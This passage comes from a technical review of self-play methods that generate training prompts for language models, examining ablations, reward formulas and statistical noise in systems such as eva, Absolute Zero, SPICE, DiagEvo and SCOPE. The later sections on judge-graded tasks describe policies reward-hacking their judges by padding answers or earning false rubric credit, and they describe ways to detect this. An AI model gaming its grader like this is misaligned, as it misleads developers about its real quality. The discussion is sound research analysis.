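Ye and colleagues used one random seed and reported no confidence intervals, but the sampling error can be roughly estimated. If each of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts is a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. If two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 3.1 points, which is larger than the gain from targeting.

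That overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same prompts and probably won or lost many of the same ones. Suppose their results differed on 100 of the 500. A lead of 2.6 points is 13 prompts, so the targeted model would have won 56 or 57 of those 100. If you flipped a fair coin 100 times, you would get a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. The full gain of 8.5 points is much harder to attribute to luck in the choice of test prompts.

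As on Arena-Hard, targeted rewriting beat untargeted rewriting on the other two benchmarks, by 1.9 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval, 1.6 on the uncorrected version and 0.19 on MT-Bench. The standard error of a single AlpacaEval win rate is about 1.8 points, so none of these differences is convincing alone. They also all compare the same two trained models, so if the targeted model came from a lucky training run, it would score better on every benchmark.

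MT-Bench scores are especially fragile. Nearly all of eva's improvement there was on the follow-up questions, where the average rose from 8.32 to 8.75, or about 34 points in total over 80 questions. In the sample answers that Ye and colleagues publish, the score rises from 3 to 10 on an arithmetic follow-up and from 2 to 10 on a logic puzzle, so these two questions may account for almost half of the gain. The judge's scores can also be noisy. In another sample, both models wrote essentially the same program for finding the median of two sorted lists, but the judge gave one an 8 and the other a 10. It marked down the first partly for not explaining that the task was impossible, although the task is possible.

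A better reason to believe in the effect is the set of runs in which Ye and colleagues changed the measurement but kept the rewriting:

| Weight given to a seed prompt | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Best reward minus worst (eva) | 60.1 |
| Best reward minus average | 60.0 |
| Best reward minus second best | 60.0 |
| Average reward | 58.5 |
| Equal weights (untargeted) | 57.5 |
| One divided by average reward | 56.7 |
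| Variance of the rewards | 54.8 |
| One divided by eva's gap | 52.3 |

Three training runs, each using a different but related estimate of regret, scored within 0.1 points of one another. A fourth run, which always took the prompts with the widest gaps instead of drawing at random, scored 59.5. If training runs varied by several points, four results this close would be unlikely, although the runs used the same test and probably many of the same seed prompts. Choosing prompts with narrow gaps also removed almost all of the benefit. In the invented round, that rule would use 67 of 100 draws on the prompt about the capital of France.

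The results for average reward also fit the theory, though both differences are small enough to be chance. Favouring prompts with low rewards, the most literal way to target failure, did slightly worse than choosing at random, while favouring prompts the policy already answered well did slightly better.

Weighting by variance scored 5.3 points below weighting by the gap between a prompt's best and worst answers, and 2.7 below no targeting at all, even though a prompt with a wide gap usually has a high variance too. Ye and colleagues point out that two prompts can have the same variance and different gaps. That's true, but with a handful of answers per prompt the two measures mostly favour the same prompts. In the invented round, variance weighting would give the dinner plan 76 draws instead of 55. This concentration can't be the whole problem, because always taking the widest gaps concentrates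 the draws even more and worked well. Either eva is surprisingly sensitive to the exact formula, or single runs can be off by several points. If single runs vary that much, the 2.6-point gain from targeting would not mean much.

Targeting probably helped in this experiment, but one run per version is too few to tell by how much. Five more runs of the targeted and untargeted versions with different random seeds would have been more informative than the additional measures.

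### Longer answers

Training also made the policy's answers longer. On Arena-Hard, the first-round DPO model's answers were on average 20% longer than the original Gemma's, and after eva they were 35% longer. Among the versions for which Ye and colleagues report lengths, those with answers more than 30% longer than the original's scored at least 57.2, while those with answers at most 20% longer scored no more than 53.2.

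This pattern doesn't prove that the judge was rewarding length, because a longer answer to a difficult question may well be better. AlpacaEval gives some idea of how much length could matter. With DPO, eva raised the uncorrected win rate by 3.9 points but the length-corrected one by only 0.3. With SimPO, the gains were 3.9 and 1.6 points. With ORPO, the corrected gain was larger (2.2 points against 1.4), so length can't explain all of eva's gains.

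Length matters less for the comparison between targeted and untargeted rewriting. Targeting's advantage on AlpacaEval didn't shrink after the correction for length, and stood at 1.9 points. Untargeted rewriting, however, scored below the model that had no second round. If length did inflate eva's results, it inflated the overall gain more than the part that comes from targeting.

### More rounds

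Ye and colleagues then continued the DPO runs, with 10,000 prompts a round in one experiment and 20,000 in another. These are the Arena-Hard scores:

| Round | New human prompts, 10,000 | eva, 10,000 | New human prompts, 20,000 | eva, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| 4 | – | 62.2 | – | 61.4 |

(The first round is the same for both methods, because eva needs a trained policy and a set of old prompts to start from.)

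eva never got worse from one round to the next. With 10,000 prompts a round, though, most of its gain came at once: 8.5 points, then 1.9, then 0.2. New human prompts did almost as well for as long as that run lasted.

With 20,000 prompts a round, eva's lead over human prompts grows to about 13 points because a second round of training on human prompts lowered the score by 6.2 points. Ye and colleagues suspect a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network trained for long enough becomes less able to learn, and suggest that eva's changing prompts protect against it. But in the smaller experiment, with half as many prompts, a second round of human prompts added 8.2 points, and it seems odd that doubling the number would reverse this. A badly chosen learning rate could also cause the drop. Ye and colleagues say they had no time for an extensive search of the training settings, so the drop is weak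 evidence for eva. It does suggest that eva is less sensitive to those settings, which would be useful in practice.

Neither experiment in the table includes an untargeted generator, so it is unknown whether the advantage of targeting in eva grows, shrinks or disappears over several rounds of rewriting.

### Drift in the prompts

Over the rounds, eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and coding, and their complexity scores rose. Both parts of the method contribute to this. When Ye and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback prompts by category, the category with the lowest average reward also had the widest gap, so sampling by gap selects more prompts from the subjects Gemma handles worst. Evol-Instruct then adds constraints and reasoning steps to whatever prompts it receives, so it would make them more complex even without targeting.

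The shift may help explain why eva improved scores much more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Ye and colleagues think the difference shows that eva helps most on challenging tasks. It could also arise because demanding, technical training prompts resemble the prompts in Arena-Hard, just as adversarial questions helped earlier models mostly on adversarial tests. These explanations are hard to tell apart. The distinction may not matter to a developer whose users ask difficult technical questions, but it does matter for a general assistant. With DPO, new human prompts gave slightly better AlpacaEval scores than eva did.

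Some of the added complexity is only in the wording. Ye and colleagues give the example of an AlpacaEval prompt that asks for a C# distributed transaction manager, a program that keeps several databases consistent. One rewrite opens with "Craft a suite of syntax for a distributed transaction coordinator", which is harder to understand than the original but barely harder to do. Another adds a real requirement, a set of unit tests. The rewrite furthest from the original drops the transaction manager and asks for a flowchart and a Java program to manage small cloud services, a realistic request in stilted wording that few users would choose.

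Ye and colleagues identify two weaknesses behind this. First, the generator receives a prompt that had a wide gap, but not the policy's answers or their scores, so it has no information about what the policy got wrong. In the dinner example, it would write the same new prompts whether the bad plan went over budget or included fish. Second, the generator works from one seed at a time, which limits variety. They recommend giving it the scored answers along with a critique, and combining several seeds. The first change would make eva's targeting much more specific.

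### Dependence on the reward model

eva relies on the reward model twice, to choose the seeds and to label the answers to the rewritten prompts. Ye and colleagues report that its gains grow with the reward model's quality. Replacing ArmoRM with Skywork, a model of 27 billion parameters, raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 55.4 to 56.1 and the Arena-Hard score from 60.1 to 60.3, while MT-Bench fell from 8.90 to 8.75. With SPPO, which needs a reward model that compares answers in pairs, going from 0.4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised Arena-Hard from 58.9 to 60.2 and improved the other scores slightly.

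A better reward model would help most training methods, because it supplies better preference labels. Ye and colleagues would have had to use different reward models for the seeds and the labels, or rerun untargeted rewriting with the stronger model, to show that it also chooses better seeds. The results are compatible with better targeting, but they could come entirely from better labels. The differences are also within sampling error.

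The drift makes this dependence riskier. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that new prompts can leave the range in which the reward model is reliable. A reward model trained on comparisons of everyday answers may be little better than chance at identifying which of two long Java programs works. Its errors could then produce wide gaps that lead eva to select the wrong prompts, a risk for any generator that seeks estimated regret. DPO would train on the same faulty scores. Mixing in old prompts reduces the problem but doesn't correct the scores.

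## Ablations of trained generators on problems with checkable answers

The model that rewrote prompts for eva followed the same instructions in every round and was not trained on the results. Other systems use reinforcement learning to train the generator as well as the policy. The generator writes a problem, the policy attempts it several times, and a formula converts the outcomes into a reward for the generator. Training then makes the generator more likely to write problems that earned above-average rewards, just as it makes the policy more likely to give answers that did. If the formula gives the highest reward to problems of medium difficulty, the generator should write harder problems as the policy improves.

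*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares two questions that the generator produced from the same passage about the solar system at different points in training. At step 50, it generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. At step 480, it generated a question about the distance from an alien planet to its star. The planet's moon is as wide as ours, is 374,000 km away, and exactly covers the star, which is as wide as the Sun. To find the answer, the policy has to use the fact that the widths and distances are in proportion.

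The effect of training the generator is hard to isolate in many of these systems, including SPICE, because one language model both writes and solves the problems, with different instructions for each task. Training it to solve problems changes the problems it writes, and training it to write problems may make it better at solving them.

### Rewards and answer keys

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the generator write a short Python program and an input for it. Running the program gives the output. The policy then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Python checks the answers, and the system runs each program twice to screen out random ones. If s is the solve rate, the generator's reward is

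1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and 0 when s = 0 or s = 1.

SPICE takes its answers from documents that the policy doesn't see. Its reward is

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02),

which is highest at a solve rate of 50%. (The term s(1 − s) is the learnability score from the research on mazes and robots.) The answer key isn't always a plain fact from the document. In the alien example, the marked answer is 149.6 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but the numbers in the question give about 149.7 million. The discrepancy did no harm because the question was multiple choice.

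For mathematics, R-Zero treats the policy's most common answer as correct. Liu and colleagues give its reward as 1 − 2|m − 0.5|, where m is the share of attempts that agree with that answer. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (SQLM; Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) also treats the most common answer as correct but uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if some but not all attempts agree and 0 if all agree or all differ. One of its generated problems was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. In the printed solution, the policy rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts had made that mistake, training would have reinforced it.

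SQLM's generator writes five tests with each programming problem and gets a reward of 1 if the policy's program passes some of the tests but not all. If one of the five expected outputs is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four, so the problem counts as medium difficulty and the generator gets the full reward for a mistake.

Here is what the formulas of Absolute Zero and SPICE pay for eight attempts at a problem:

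| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward is highest when one of eight attempts succeeds, while SPICE's is highest when four do. But eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solve rate. If the true rate is 10%, all eight fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), which makes the problem look impossible, and exactly one succeeds 38% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's formula, the same problem therefore gets either no reward or close to the maximum, depending mostly on luck.

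As with the generator that inserted bugs into software, this noise moves the best target to problems the policy solves about a quarter of the time. Averaged over many sets of eight attempts, Absolute Zero's reward is 0.47 for problems with a true solve rate of 10%, peaks at 0.65 for a rate of 26%, and falls to 0.50 at 50%. Using sixteen attempts would reduce the share of 10% problems on which every attempt fails from 43% to 19%, but would require twice as much sampling. A generator that learns from thousands of problems can average out much of this noise, but a filter that judges each problem separately can't.

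Liu and colleagues compared several of these rewards within SPICE, using a four-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 44.9 on eleven benchmarks with their own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 41.4 with a reward of 1 for any problem solved at least once but not every time. They also list 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but this is probably not a test of the formula, because the eleven scores behind that average are identical to those they report for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on code without documents. The other results suggest that a reward that rises gradually towards medium difficulty works better than an all-or-nothing one, though Liu and colleagues report only one score for each.

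### When only the policy is trained

A direct way to find out what the generator's training adds is to remove its reward and keep training the policy on the problems it writes. Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both did this. *CompassPlay* repeats the Absolute Zero comparison on a version of the same base model specialised for code. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, ran a similar ablation on OPT-Zero, which trains a model to turn stories about planning problems into equations and code. These are the average scores:

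| System and test | Before training | Only the policy trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, code and mathematics | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay*, code | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay*, mathematics | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| SQLM, multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| SQLM, algebra | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| SQLM, programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |
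| OPT-Zero, six optimisation benchmarks | – | 75.1 | 81.6 |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 80% of the gain remained when they didn't train the generator. The other 1.4 points could be chance, since five more correct answers on the two 30-question mathematics competitions included in the average would raise it by that much. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the generator may not be the most critical part of their system. Variety seems to have mattered more than difficulty in this experiment. The average fell from 46.8 to 43.8 when they stopped showing the generator earlier problems and telling it to write something different, and to 43.3 when the policy practised only predicting outputs.

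The *CompassPlay* comparison suggests the same conclusion, though it has three runs with the generator's reward and only one without it. The reward added 1.9 points on code. It did not change the average mathematics score, but the policy trained without it scored about five points higher on one set of competition problems and six points lower on another.

Absolute Zero's ablation is close to an untargeted control, since the generator keeps writing problems and the policy trains on whatever passes the validity checks. But the generator shares its weights with the policy, so training the policy also changes the generator. It may write better problems just because it has become better at programming. A generator with separate, frozen weights might do worse.

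SQLM also uses shared weights. Chen and colleagues trained its generator every step, every five steps, every ten steps or never, and ran each version three times. Training every five steps worked best on algebra and programming, and the table gives those results. But on algebra, never training the generator (56.3) did slightly better than training it every step (55.6) or every ten steps (54.6). Chen and colleagues report each run's highest test score, and seem to have chosen the five-step interval by comparing test scores. Both choices tend to inflate the apparent benefit of training the generator. The tests were also small, with 100 algebra questions and 123 programming problems.

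Much of SQLM's gain in algebra may come from learning the required answer format. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the policy only for using that format, its algebra score rose from 44.0 to 55.3, almost as high as the 56.3 it reached when they rewarded answers but never trained the generator. On multiplication, the format reward gave 82.6, well below the 93.4 from rewarding answers, so the policy did learn to calculate better on that task.

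### OPT-Zero and the benefit of writing problems

Training the generator made the largest difference in OPT-Zero. The generator writes a set of equations, code to solve them, and a story that presents them as a practical decision. In an early example, a factory has to divide limited materials and labour between two products. Gurobi, a separate optimisation program, solves the equations to supply the correct answer. The policy receives only the story. Gurobi doesn't check whether the story includes every number in the equations, so an unanswerable story can still have a valid answer key.

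OPT-Zero rewards its generator with the product of three scores. The problem must be solvable, the generator's code should agree with Gurobi, and the equations should have enough variables and constraints that depend on one another. The reward doesn't include the solve rate because estimating it would take several attempts per draft, which Jiang and colleagues consider too much computation. The policy's results affect the reward through the target size. After each round, the policy attempts each new problem eight times, and the target moves towards the typical size of the problems it solved more than 25% but no more than 75% of the time.

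A filter then removes problems that the policy solved in none or all of its eight attempts. This should catch many stories with missing numbers, but it also discards 43% of problems with a true solve rate of 10%. The filter isn't part of the generator's training, so the version without that training probably still targeted the policy's weaknesses to some extent.

Without generator training, the average over six benchmarks fell from 81.6 to 75.1. One benchmark has only 42 problems, so a single answer changes its score by 2.4 points. But the drop was similar when all 1,492 test problems were weighted equally, from 90.3% to 84.3%, or about 90 problems. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the generator only for correct problems, with no score for structure, the six-benchmark average was 76.7. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on rewarding structure as well as correctness. They also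 report that the structural reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

Better problems may not explain the whole difference. OPT-Zero's generator has to write the same kind of equations and code that the policy writes, so training it gives the shared model more practice at the same task. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained only as a generator averaged 69.1 on the benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for Qwen3-8B, an off-the-shelf model of the same family and size. Training the generator also took 22.9 of the 71.4 hours they list for the main run, so the version without generator training probably used less computation. They could have tested whether the problems themselves were better by saving the problems from both versions and training a new model on each set.

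Liu and colleagues found that the policy in SPICE improved more slowly when they didn't train the generator. They also trained the policy on questions that a fixed generator with 32 billion parameters wrote from documents. SPICE's own generator shared the policy's weights and had between three and eight billion parameters, but SPICE scored 1.9 to 4.2 points higher with all four policies they tested. The advantage could come from problems that adapt to the policy, or from what the policy learns by writing questions about documents.

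SPICE's generator adapted during training. Liu and colleagues saved copies of the model at different points in training and gave each copy's questions to a policy from step 200, which answered 55% of the early questions correctly but only 35% of the late ones. The questions became harder for that policy, but this result doesn't show that they became more useful for training.

### Medium difficulty and usefulness

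Two problems can be equally hard for the policy and teach it different things. Suppose it solves half of its attempts at each of two problems: multiplying two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and finding the original price of a discounted jacket. Every solve-rate formula gives both problems the same reward, but the jacket problem is probably more useful if the developers want an assistant for a clothes shop. A third problem might have a 50% solve rate because its answer key is wrong and half of the policy's attempts make the same mistake, in which case training on it would do harm.

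A more precise reward formula doesn't solve this, because the solve rate contains no information about which skill a problem exercises. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports drift in long runs, which this missing information also makes possible. Researchers have tried measuring how much the policy improves, predicting the improvement from gradients, and giving the generator information about the policy's errors.

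### Rewarding improvement

SOAR, which Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, directly measures how much generated problems improve the policy. It trains a copy of the policy on a group of generated problems, then tests the copy on a set of reference problems. The generator's reward for every problem in the group is the copy's increase in accuracy. If the copy solved 10 of 32 reference problems before training and 12 afterwards, the reward is 2/32, or about 6 percentage points. A group of hard problems that are irrelevant to the reference problems should earn nothing.

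The disadvantage is the computing time needed to train a copy for each measurement. *CompassPlay* includes a reimplementation of SOAR, since no public code was available. Each step required 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours, or about 5.5 per step (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The feedback was also coarse. The 256 problems generated in each step shared only two to four different rewards, so a useless problem in a good group received the same reward as a useful one. The reimplementation's final accuracy on code and mathematics was lower than that of the CompassPlay method, but this result comes from a single run, by researchers who had to reconstruct a method that competes with their own.

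CompassPlay estimates the improvement without training a copy of the policy. It computes the policy's training gradients on the new problem and on the reference set, g and g_ref. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the error on the reference set by approximately η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the dot product of the two gradients.

If a policy has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the reference gradient, and one with gradient (0, 5) has a dot product of 0. Training on the second problem therefore shouldn't help with the reference set, even if both are equally difficult. A problem with gradient (30, 40) has a dot product of 30, although it pushes the policy in the same direction as (3, 4). CompassPlay therefore divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives 0.6 for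 (3, 4) and (30, 40) and 0 for (0, 5). In single runs, this version scored 2.3 points higher on code and 3.0 points higher on mathematics than the undivided product. The reward still applies only to problems that the policy solves in some but not all attempts.

CompassPlay outscored Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on code and 2.7 on mathematics, but the advantage is more convincing on code. The standard deviation on code was 0.2 points across the three CompassPlay runs and 0.7 across the three Absolute Zero runs. On mathematics, the standard deviations were 2.9 and 1.1, so the 2.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. CompassPlay's 2.3-point advantage on mathematics over the single run without a generator reward is also within this range of variation.

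CompassPlay's 32 solved reference problems also gave it information that Absolute Zero's generator lacked. They come from the same collection as one of the mathematics benchmarks, though the problems themselves didn't overlap. Supplying solved problems is a reasonable way to specify the goal of training, but it gives up the aim of training without outside problems. It also makes the choice of reference problems important, since a generator given only discount problems might neglect every other kind.

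A full CompassPlay run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, or about half a GPU-hour per step. That is less than a tenth of the GPU time per step of the SOAR reimplementation. Unlike a solve-rate reward, CompassPlay requires calculating gradients for the reference set and for each eligible problem. In the theorem-proving experiment, where CompassPlay also rewards novelty, it proved as many target theorems as the solve-rate reward did in 150 iterations, with 40% fewer GPU-hours. Each method had only one run.

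The gradients are also only approximate, because they are computed for imitating a correct solution, while the policy learns by reinforcement. In a test with one run of each version, using reinforcement-learning gradients for both the new problem and the reference set took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and gave worse results with the same amount of computation.

### Recording the causes of errors

Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, describe DiagEvo, which gives the generator written descriptions of the policy's weaknesses. Ye and colleagues recommended a similar change for eva, whose generator never saw what the policy got wrong. DiagEvo keeps R-Zero's reward for medium difficulty and changes what the generator is asked to write about.

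After each round of training, a separate language model, the diagnostician, compares a failed attempt with one that reached the accepted answer to find the earliest point where their reasoning differs. It then describes the cause of the failure without the details of the problem. For the jacket problem, it might write "adds percentage changes that apply to different amounts". DiagEvo stores this cause under a broader skill, such as percentages, and counts how often it recurs. In the next round, the generator writes some problems about stored causes and some with no cause specified, so it can still discover new weaknesses.

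The balance between problems with and without a specified cause depends on how many failures the active causes account for. Let F₁ be the number of failures after the first round, F the current number, and k a constant that the developers choose. The probability of writing a problem with no specified cause is F₁/(F₁ + F/k). With 200 failures after the first round, 100 now and k = 1, it is 200/300, or two-thirds. If the percentage mistake accounts for 30 of the 100 current failures, 30% of the remaining third of new problems target it, or one in ten overall.

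When the policy's answers to problems about a cause are consistent enough, DiagEvo marks the cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly. It may still write a problem that combines that cause with an active one from the same skill. If the mistake returns, the cause becomes active again. The system has no outside answer key, so "mastered" means only that the answers agree, and a policy that always makes the same mistake with percentages would also pass. To reduce unreliable labels, a filter requires the most common answer to have a clear lead over the second most common.

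On nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, DiagEvo did better than R-Zero and the other self-play systems in the comparison with all three policies:

| Policy | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | DiagEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.7 | 34.9 | 38.4 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

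The DiagEvo scores are averages of three runs. Wei and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves but took the SPICE and DARC scores from the DARC paper. The gain of 3.6 to 7.0 points over R-Zero combines the effects of the memory of stored causes, the stricter filter and the diagnostician. Wei and colleagues report that the memory and the filter both contributed.

The diagnostician may also bring in knowledge from outside the loop, because it is already trained to follow instructions, while the policies start as base models. It has to read every failed attempt on the problems that pass the filter, match each cause with those in the memory and merge duplicates, which takes computation that R-Zero doesn't need. A small model seems to be enough for this, since using a diagnostician with 235 billion parameters instead of four billion raised the averages by only 0.6 to 0.8 points.

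## Experiments on open-ended tasks graded by a judge model

No program can check whether a resignation email has the right tone, so a reward model or a judge model has to grade it. A low grade may mean that the policy answered badly or that the grader undervalued a good answer, and a generator rewarded for low grades gets the same reward either way.

For example, a judge that undervalues short responses might give the answer "Lima" a grade of 0.3 when the prompt is "In one word, what is the capital of Peru?" A generator rewarded for low grades would then write more prompts that call for one-word answers, although the policy has no weakness there. Training on these prompts would teach the policy to pad its answers, which would raise its grades but make the policy worse.

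*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The policy exploits the judge when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. True quality isn't observable, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second, stronger judge to grade the same responses throughout training. Both judges' scores rise and fall together if the training judge is only more generous by a fixed amount. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

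### How much of a rising grade is real

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on fixed sets of medical and science prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The training judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that, according to the training judge, the policy had just begun to meet. The training judge's credit for a criterion counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

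With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upwards. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit for half of a two-part criterion, for claims the response only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

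Training with the stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. After this training, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while models that graded without it preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. A generator could make this problem worse if it learns to write prompts whose rubrics omit accuracy.

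### SCOPE: grading against a hidden document

SCOPE (May 2026), by Kwan and colleagues, builds tasks from Wikipedia articles that are hidden from the policy. The generator reads an article and searches for related material, then writes a task that asks for a long answer, a summary, a plan or an essay. The judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, checks that the task identifies its subject clearly and relates to the article, then writes three to five criteria. The policy does its own searches and answers each task eight times.

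If g is the mean share of criteria that the answers meet, the generator's difficulty reward is

1 − |g − 0.5| / 0.5.

With four criteria and eight answers, the judge makes 32 decisions. If it decides that the criterion is met in 20 of them, g is 0.625 and the reward is 0.75. The reward is 1 when g is 0.5, and 0 when every answer meets every criterion or no answer meets any. A task that fails a quality check earns no difficulty reward. Before the policy trains, a filter also removes tasks with a mean grade below 0.2 or above 0.8.

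A mean grade of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a useful task. If all eight answers meet the same two of four criteria, the generator gets the full reward, but the grades are identical and GRPO can't learn anything from them. The mean reliably indicates the spread only when each answer scores either 0 or 1.

SCOPE also limits the benefit of long answers, which the judge tends to overrate. It multiplies the policy's grade by a factor that is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 0.05 from 2,048 tokens. For a length n between those limits, the factor is

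0.05 + 0.475 × (1 + cos(π(n − 1024)/1024)).

At 1,536 tokens, the factor is 0.525, so an answer that meets three of four criteria gets 0.39 instead of 0.75.

The generator's tasks changed as it trained. Its first question about an article on the cargo ship El Faro was which hurricane the ship was near when it sank. By the third iteration, the question was whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. The policy could answer that well only by finding the results of the accident investigation.

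Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts. These are the average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by GPT-5.4-mini:

| Policy | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE therefore did about as well as the curated prompts, but the prompts were not the only difference. Stronger, frontier models wrote the rubrics for the curated prompts, while SCOPE's judge wrote its own from documents. SCOPE also aimed for 5,120 filtered tasks per iteration, or more than 15,000 over three iterations, and used more computation. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require having the same model write the rubrics for both sets.

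The averages also don't show that the curated prompts beat SCOPE on WildBench with all three policies, by 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8 points. This matters for a general assistant because WildBench consists of real users' requests. The differences are small, but one would expect them if SCOPE's tasks are less like users' requests. On creative writing, SCOPE beat the curated prompts with all three policies, by 2.0 to 7.4 points.

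### What keeps SCOPE working

Kwan and colleagues removed parts of SCOPE in separate runs with Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Average after three iterations |
|---|---|
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Generator frozen after the first iteration | 40.5 |
| No quality checks | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |
| No training at all | 37.7 |

The frozen generator is the closest to an untargeted control. It kept writing new tasks, but they became too easy. By the third iteration, the policy's mean grade on them was 0.71, compared with 0.48 in the full system. SCOPE kept about half of its gain with the frozen generator (2.8 of 5.4 points). Because that generator had already trained for one iteration, the other 2.6 points measure the benefit of continuing to adapt the generator to the policy, which may be less than the full benefit of targeting.

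The safeguards mattered more. Without quality checks, the generator drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the document but still produced middling grades. Without the length penalty, the policy shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers until training collapsed. Both versions performed about as well as full SCOPE for two iterations and then did worse than the untrained model in the third, so a shorter experiment would have missed both failures.

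The mix of tasks mattered about as much as keeping the generator up to date. Leaving out one of the four task types lowered the average score by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Without essays and other writing tasks, the creative writing score fell to 20.3, below the 24.9 measured before any training.

The quality of the criteria mattered more than the grader's size. In a test of one further iteration, using a four-billion-parameter model to write the criteria lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using graders with four to 32 billion parameters changed it by at most 0.7. For a task about a planned sports arena, the small model's criteria required "key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic could provide. The eight-billion-parameter model's criteria required specific facts, such as who bought the basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003.

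When Kwan and colleagues ran SCOPE for six iterations, it kept improving and reached 44.8, but the gain per iteration shrank from about two points to 0.4.

### J-Zero: training the judge as well

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge along with the generator and the policy, because a frozen judge can become uninformative once the policy's answers are all good enough to score highly. The generator's reward is one minus the judge's mean score for the policy's answers, with a deduction for near-duplicate tasks. The policy then trains on the tasks where its answers' scores have the highest standard deviation.

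These two rules favour different prompts. Suppose four answers to an impossible prompt score 0.04, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06, while four to a frontier prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Before any deduction, the generator's reward is 0.95 for the impossible prompt and 0.50 for the frontier one. The selection step would favour the frontier prompt, which protects the policy, but the generator would still learn to write more impossible ones.

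After each round, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of answer pair. Chu and colleagues decide which answer is better from how the system produced it, so the judge's own scores play no part:

- The policy and the generator answer the same task, and the policy's answer counts as better, because only the policy has trained to answer.
- The policy answers a task directly, then answers it again in parts. The generator chooses the parts and combines the results, and the combined answer counts as better than the direct one.

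Chu and colleagues trained policies with four and eight billion parameters. On average, J-Zero scored 4.2 points higher than R-Zero on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended tasks. R-Zero is a weak baseline for open-ended tasks because it rewards agreement with the most common answer. About two-thirds of J-Zero's open-ended gain over the untrained models came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the smaller policy's score rose from 6.2 to 28.6.

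Those policies were base models, not yet trained to be useful assistants. Feedback from a judge that already reflects people's preferences can improve such a model a lot, even on ordinary prompts. When Chu and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, the open-ended score rose only from 17.0 to 17.3 and the score on checkable tasks from 44.1 to 46.0. This is one small model, but it is closer to the usual starting point for further preference training.

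The four-billion-parameter policy improved on both kinds of task for ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero, another self-play system, peaked after two. Chu and colleagues chose when to stop each run using the benchmark scores, which slightly inflates every method's results.

They also ran J-Zero with the judge frozen, using judges of two sizes:

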